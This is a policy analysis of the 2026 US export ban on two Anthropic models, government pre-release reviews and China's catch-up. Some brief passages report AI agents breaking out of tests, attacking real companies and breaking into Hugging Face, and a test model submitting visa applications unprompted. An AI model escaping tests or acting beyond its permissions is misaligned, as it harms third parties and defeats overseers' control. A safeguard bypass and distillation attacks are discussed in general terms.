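Attackers and defenders of software both begin by looking for a mistake in a program and checking whether someone could exploit it. The defender then fixes the mistake, while the attacker writes a program that exploits it. Offense and defense overlap this closely in few other kinds of engineering. A team that designs a missile, for example, does little of the work needed to shoot one down.

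Attackers and defenders can also use the results quickly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a model like Mythos can help banks, utilities and hospitals find and repair flaws, but that criminals could use the same flaws to freeze payments or shut down hospitals. This is probably why officials treated a model as both a weapon and a defence in computer security before they did in other fields. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in the spring, while officials elsewhere in government worried about who else might get it.

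Anthropic had already restricted access itself. In April it started Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme that gave organisations Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some to be less careful about who used them, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms were taking part by early June.

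Glasswing admitted users based on their organisation and purpose. This approach suits defensive work, because large software companies employ people from many countries and sell to customers in many more. It also means no country can keep all the benefit to itself. If a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the fix protects Chinese servers as well as American ones once their owners install it.

### From release to ban and back

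Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When the classifiers block a request about computer security, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, but didn't find a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

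Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then reported a way to bypass the safeguards. The report reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

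On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required an individual licence before the company could send either model abroad or give it to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The licence requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Within hours the company had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but its other models stayed available.

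Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. The government barred Fable 5 for another four days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This made some sense, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5, while only a few selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

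The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to lend staff to help with the testing. It said it would quickly tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards and let them test the fixes. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

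Anthropic does not say whether the Commerce Department demanded any of this. Some of it continued work that the company and the government had been doing for nearly two years. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still consulting officials about access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed this letter and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

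Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter went much further, covering every foreigner, whatever they used the model for, which the law firm says has no precedent.

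It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that foreigners could use cloud software without a licence as long as they did not receive its source code or underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the model's weights. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

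The Commerce Department might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but this is a weak argument that the law already covers access. In distillation, customers collect a huge number of a model's answers and use them to train a model of their own. Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Ordinary software carries a similar danger, because a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program. Yet under the export rules, showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation may still be a good reason to change the law.

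Rozenshtein considers what else officials might have controlled. The models' weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers rather than its customers. Some of those researchers might be needed to fix the safeguards. Officials could also argue that a particular answer, such as working attack code, is controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

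The House of Representatives' vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote use. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres mostly avoids this problem by requiring a licence to ship the chips, since shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export.

No court has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore try the same method again. Kessler told the committee that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the voluntary review process set up by Executive Order 14409.

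### Why a nationality rule failed online

Under the letter, an American engineer in New York could use Fable 5 without a licence, but a French colleague there on a temporary visa could not. A company selling online usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

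Even a very good check would have left it exposed. If a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and its check catches 99.9% of the foreigners, 50,000 would still get through, and each could be a violation. A rule for a short list of organisations is much easier to follow, particularly if it also covers their foreign employees, as the letter of 26 June did.

The problem was harder still when companies called the model from their own software. Anthropic can see which company's account a request comes from, but often not who made it. A customer in Brazil might type a question into a shop's website, which passes it to Fable 5. An agent might call the model overnight while nobody is at work. A nationality rule is also hard to apply when a single use has several users, such as an engineering team that may include people from several countries who all work on the code the model writes.

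Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool, agent and sales platform that could reach either model. Some software automatically switches to the newest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The law firm also told companies to check which foreign employees and contractors had access, and to record when they cut it off. Companies could switch to Opus 4.8, but some first had to check that their contracts and industry rules allowed the change. If a company had not prepared a substitute, its product could stop working.

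### How serious was the reported bypass?

The two sides disagree about what the Amazon researchers found. Sacks said it amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, officials claimed that it gave users of Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

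Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the reported method gave an attacker almost nothing new, and an American ban could not cut off access to Kimi.

The flaws in this comparison were easy enough for weak models to find, so it does not settle how far the method could go. The method might have unlocked only easy tasks, as Anthropic says, or it might also have worked on hard ones that the researchers had not tried. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and it claims that the method got only such requests through.

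The government has not published any evidence for its view. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated the risks. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the original and the improved safeguards are extremely strong. If they also thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see why the reported bypass justified a worldwide ban.

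On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case, because it named the models it compared and outsiders with access to the report could repeat the tests. Officials had less information when they acted. Within three days of the launch, they had learned of a way past the safeguards, and only those safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic considers better than nearly any human expert at finding and exploiting flaws. A short pause to investigate could have been reasonable, but the letter was badly suited to that purpose because it did not forbid Americans in the United States from trying the same method.

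Anthropic also doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to trick, so a government that banned every model with a known bypass would stop nearly all releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The bypass in the Amazon report would apparently score low on the first criterion, though the companies drafting the scale want to keep selling their models.

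Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the ban. However, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

### What the ban cost

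Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July, or nearly $180 million a day. If a tenth of that revenue had depended on the two models, and none of the affected customers had switched to Opus 4.8, the company would have lost about $320 million over 18 days. The real loss was probably smaller, since many customers could switch.

The ban could still have been worth this cost if the danger was real. If there was a 5% chance that the bypass unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do and that attackers would then have caused $20 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, far more than Anthropic's lost sales. At a 1% chance, it would be $200 million, and the ban would not have been worth it. Officials needed a good estimate of that chance, but they and Anthropic did most of the necessary technical work after the ban had started.

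The ban also interrupted defensive work. Glasswing's American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some others waited longer. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the partners presumably still had Mythos Preview and lost only the newer model's improvements. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings saw ordinary defensive questions in them and called the government's response an "own goal". CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the ban also angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

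Since the ban ended, customers have gotten somewhat less engineering work from Fable 5 than they did at its launch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and it succeeded about half as often as Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

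### Engineering labour or fear of misuse

The letter's wording suggests that the government wanted to keep an advantage over other countries. The letter restricted foreigners everywhere but not Americans in the United States, and it cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. But IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and that the nationality rule came with it. If so, the wording is weak evidence of the government's motive, and the way the ban ended is better evidence.

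| | Expected if the aim was to deny foreigners engineering labour | Expected if the aim was to prevent misuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the ban | When rivals had caught up, or officials had found a way to exclude them | When the safeguards were better | Anthropic improved the safeguards and promised more cooperation |
| Fable 5 | Access for Americans and perhaps close allies | Access for everyone, with dangerous requests blocked | Access worldwide, with dangerous requests blocked |
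| Mythos 5 | Access for US organisations, without their foreign staff | Access for trusted defenders | Access for selected US organisations, including their foreign staff |

The government apparently worried about a narrow set of abilities, those useful for attacking computers, rather than about software engineering in general. The strongest evidence is the return of Fable 5, which gave foreign engineers back nearly all of the model's skill at writing and repairing ordinary software, even though Anthropic had warned that foreign laboratories were using its models' answers to train their own. A government that placed a high value on denying foreigners that labour would have been reluctant to allow this.

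Officials' treatment of Mythos 5 suggests that they valued defensive security engineering. They restored access for organisations that protect American infrastructure before deciding what to do about Fable 5, and accepted that some of those organisations' staff were foreign. This is evidence that they wanted the model's engineering work for American defence, but not that they wanted to deny it to others.

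The ban may also have been partly meant to keep the model's abilities from rivals, a motive that had little to do with the bypass. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model's abilities. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. In his statement on lifting the ban, Lutnick spoke of strengthening "America's leadership in AI", but officials say this about most AI policies.

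CAISI's assessment from June would help settle the question. If it measured how much damage an attacker could do with Fable 5, the motive was probably to prevent misuse. If it estimated how much faster Chinese laboratories could develop software or train their own models, the motive was at least partly denial. If the department imposed such a ban again, its licensing decisions would also be evidence. Refusing a British hospital's security team while approving an American firm with weaker controls would suggest that officials cared more about national advantage than misuse. So would a ban on a model that was excellent at designing chips but no better than its competitors at breaking into computers.

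## Government approval of who may use new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department banned the export of two Anthropic models. The order took a milder approach, under which companies voluntarily let the government examine a new model before they release it. By the end of June, though, officials had persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public release, and in July they were reportedly choosing which organisations could use new models first.

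### The text of the order

By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, although Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The arrival of models like Mythos, which could find software flaws very quickly, prompted this change. Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. The version he signed on 2 June was narrower than the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

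Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review process. It starts with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that designed excellent missiles but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The benchmark is therefore better suited to preventing cyberattacks than to keeping engineering labour from the government's rivals.

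A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how much longer the public must wait. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

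By its own terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can refuse a review without breaking any rule in it. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a company that accepts a review has no claim under the order if officials are slow or unfair.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought companies could come to feel obliged to follow the arrangement. The secrecy of the benchmark adds to the pressure. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

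### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

Officials did not wait for the framework for these reviews, which was due on 1 August. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government was therefore behind the delay.

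OpenAI agreed. It thought a limited preview was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (The National, 2026). It also objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). No published order compelled the company, but officials had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so refusing might have had much worse consequences for it than a short delay. On 8 July, after 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

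Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who could join their security programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, but on 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over that choice. Its report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. One of them expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner. According to the report, a new White House programme called Gold Eagle would decide which companies could use new models. The order set up Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair.

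A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts may be compatible, because a company that shows officials its list of partners and removes every name they dislike still formally makes the final decision. But after the GPT-5.6 release, it is hard to believe that officials had no influence over timing.

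*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access under this informal process by early August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

### The August framework and GPT-6 Astra

Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. The order had told them to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

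The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers closed models but not open-source ones. During the review, the models reportedly stay in secure environments, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of them for 30 days. If that is right, the review could slow a company that relies on its newest model to help build the next one.

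Exempting open models makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, because developers cannot recall published weights. Officials may have thought that open models were too weak to matter, or that foreign developers would ignore the process anyway. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If it is also about as good at cyberattacks, holding back an American model for a month protects defenders much less.

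OpenAI's next major release was more clearly its own decision. On 1 September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for computer security in its own safety rules. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

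Officials may have asked for some of these limits too. But OpenAI was applying its own risk levels to models months before Trump signed the order, and it had good reasons to be careful because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Customers also got most of Astra's engineering skill almost at once, while OpenAI restricted the part most useful for attacks, whereas most customers had to wait for any access to GPT-5.6.

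### What a head start is worth

A state that influences who gets a model first can give those users a valuable benefit while giving up almost nothing. To see what 30 days of early access might be worth to a defender, suppose a new model can find 200 serious flaws in an agency's software that nobody could find before. The agency repairs five a day, so fixing them all takes 40 days. The danger depends on how many flaws remain open after attackers get the model, and for how long. This can be measured in flaw-days, where one flaw-day is one flaw left open for one day.

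If everyone gets the model at once, the agency has an average of 100 flaws open over the 40 days, or 4,000 flaw-days. If the agency gets it 30 days early, it repairs 150 flaws before attackers can start. The other 50 take ten more days, with an average of 25 open, or 250 flaw-days. The table compares this agency with a small utility that has the same flaws but can repair only one a day.

| Head start | Flaw-days at five repairs a day | Flaw-days at one repair a day |
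|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 days | 1,960 | 17,672 |
| 30 days | 250 | 14,450 |

If each flaw-day brings a 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack that does $50 million of damage, 30 days of earlier access are worth about $9.4 million to the agency, and 12 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, are worth about $5.1 million. For the utility, 30 days are worth about $13.9 million, but it still faces an expected loss of $36 million afterwards, so it needs more people to make repairs as well as earlier access.

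These figures are illustrative, and they assume that attackers have no other model as good. They also leave out everyone who isn't on the list. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so customers who are slow to install it may be in more danger for a while. The order's 30 days are for the government, and a private partner gets only the time between its own access and the public release.

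The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations would benefit from early access but are the least likely to have staff who can use it. Large software companies can use it immediately, and their fixes protect millions of customers. Choosing mostly large companies could therefore be sensible, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose them for that reason.

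Early access also gives a firm more engineering labour than its competitors have. If a company employs 1,000 engineers at $250,000 a year each, and the new model raises their output by 5%, exclusive use for 30 days is worth about $1 million. That is much less than the security benefit in the example. Early access could be worth far more to a firm that sells security software, or to one of two contractors bidding for the same weapon.

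### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real companies, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

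In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

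The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to give Trump a report on the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. It also asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cybersecurity, biological threats and control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

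Michael's task is to develop a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's leaders told companies "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

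Early warnings could make sudden bans less likely, because officials would hear about a bypass from the developer instead of from a competitor or an investor. But Anthropic would have to send its most damaging information to a system designed by the official who wrote the case for banning the company from the Pentagon, so it may report only the minimum required. The charter reportedly raises the possibility of requiring reports by law, which would at least let Congress decide what companies must disclose and how officials may use it.

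For now, enforcement depends on existing law. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson leads a committee that coordinates the two agencies.

On 3 December members of the group met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the Accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Four weeks is very little time to find auditors who can test a frontier model, and the companies will be hiring their own auditors.

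### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, in which officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export ban on Anthropic's models acts as a threat to any company that considers refusing to comply.

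The main risk it describes is favouritism. In one of its hypothetical cases, officials give the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. In another, the president holds back one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in releases its own. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But according to one federal court, officials have already punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon, so the concern is reasonable.

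Other critics cite free speech and competition with China. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that both developers and users of AI have First Amendment rights, and that nobody knows what factors officials consider. Sacks thinks the delays help China. When Kimi K3 came out, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and argued that other countries will not follow American rules.

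The administration replies that companies take part by choice. A stronger defence is that the danger arrived faster than Congress could act. A law written in response to Mythos Preview would have had to pass in about two months to cover Fable 5. Intelligence agencies may also know of threats they cannot describe in public. Secrecy about the tests is also useful because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold.

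Several critics accept some government control over releases but object to the lack of rules. De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress thinks presidents may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, which used published key lengths, so companies knew which products were covered while the government's methods stayed secret. She wants published criteria for AI too, along with written reasons, a right of appeal and public statistics. Under her proposal, a company could release its model if officials had not restricted it by the end of the review period.

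Defenders of the current process could answer that skill at hacking, unlike the length of an encryption key, is not easy to measure. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. De Mooy herself thinks training computation is a poor measure of risk, because further training that uses little computation can make a model more dangerous without taking it past the threshold. Officials could still publish which kinds of ability lead to a review without revealing the tests.

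The government would probably lose little by accepting a deadline with automatic release. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days, and if they found something alarming in another model, they could still restrict it under an existing law, with reasons that a court could examine. The voluntary process is harder to challenge than a licence would be. An affected customer could sue over the Commerce Department's letter banning Anthropic's models. But when officials only ask a company to wait, there may be no formal decision to take to court, and the company has little incentive to annoy the people who will review its next model.

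Secrecy about the list of partners is the hardest to defend. Publishing the criteria for admitting a bank or a hospital would not help anyone attack a computer, and it would let rejected organisations see whether officials had applied the criteria fairly.

Congress could settle much of this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require security tests, independent audits and more openness from developers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for restricting models. In August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration what standards it uses to judge a model dangerous, which agencies decide and what a company can do if it disagrees, according to Fortune (2026). Representative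 Lori Trahan, another Democrat, complained in October that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Without asking Congress, a later president could abolish the force or start requiring its approval for every release.

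## How China and US allies respond to restricted models

When American officials decide who may use a new model, foreign governments have even less influence than American companies do. A government that could lose access can build its own model, run an open-weight one, train a model on the restricted model's outputs, or bargain for access. The table gives a rough cost and delay for each choice.

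| Choice | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year to stay close behind, and far more to lead | Seven months on average for China, and longer for a country starting from nothing |
| Run an open-weight model | Chips, electricity and staff | About four to seven months |
| Train on a rival's outputs | A few million dollars for the outputs, plus the training | Several months, and only for models that outsiders can use |
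| Bargain for access | Concessions and continued dependence | Two weeks for some US organisations in June 2026, and longer for some foreign ones |

### Building models with fewer chips

Since 2023, American developers have made every leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months.

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as China's MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies can save computing power by inventing better methods or imitating other companies'. Epoch AI doubts that this could make up for a tenfold difference, because richer companies can test more ideas and can imitate too. Imitation also takes time. Academics needed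 about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, and a company that learns of a new method must still train a model with it, which might take another three months.

The final training run can be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100-class chips could do that in 13 days. Renting them at the spot price used earlier would cost about $6 million. But Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A medium-sized country could easily afford the final run, but it would also need a team that knew what to train.

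Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

The Chinese state has also invested heavily in chips. In 2024 it set up a third fund for the industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and in 2025 it added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are still "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's chip controls, so his estimate is not neutral.

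Most Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces this to the scramble that followed the US chip controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later. Publishing suits a company with few chips, because users can run the model on their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

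Other countries can use these models too, but they depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of them had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

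In June, researchers at the software company Graphistry made a similar accusation, suggesting that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Silence does not confirm either claim. Anthropic's accusation has a better basis than Graphistry's because Anthropic can see its own account records, but outsiders cannot check those records. Distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

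Copying a model this way costs little. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. Even at $20 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Opus 5.5, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million.

A distilled model is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. To reason well in many settings, a model also has to learn by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broadly capable model by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

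Distilling a model requires querying it, so restricting access prevents foreigners from training their own models on its answers as well as from using it for work. This works only while the restriction lasts. Once Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide, anyone who could open enough accounts could again collect its answers, except those its classifiers blocked.

### How far behind other models are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

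AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

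The gap looks similar in broader tests. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the best American models when CAISI (2026) and AISI tested its skill at cyberattacks, although its results on other benchmarks suggested that China had nearly closed the gap. Dario Amodei had estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later, K3 rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. In the attack tests, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished one attempt in ten, against six or seven in ten for those models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript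 in the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for attack code, which leaves fewer answers to copy. If distillation is the reason, the classifiers on public models have slowed Chinese progress in cyberattacks without any export ban.

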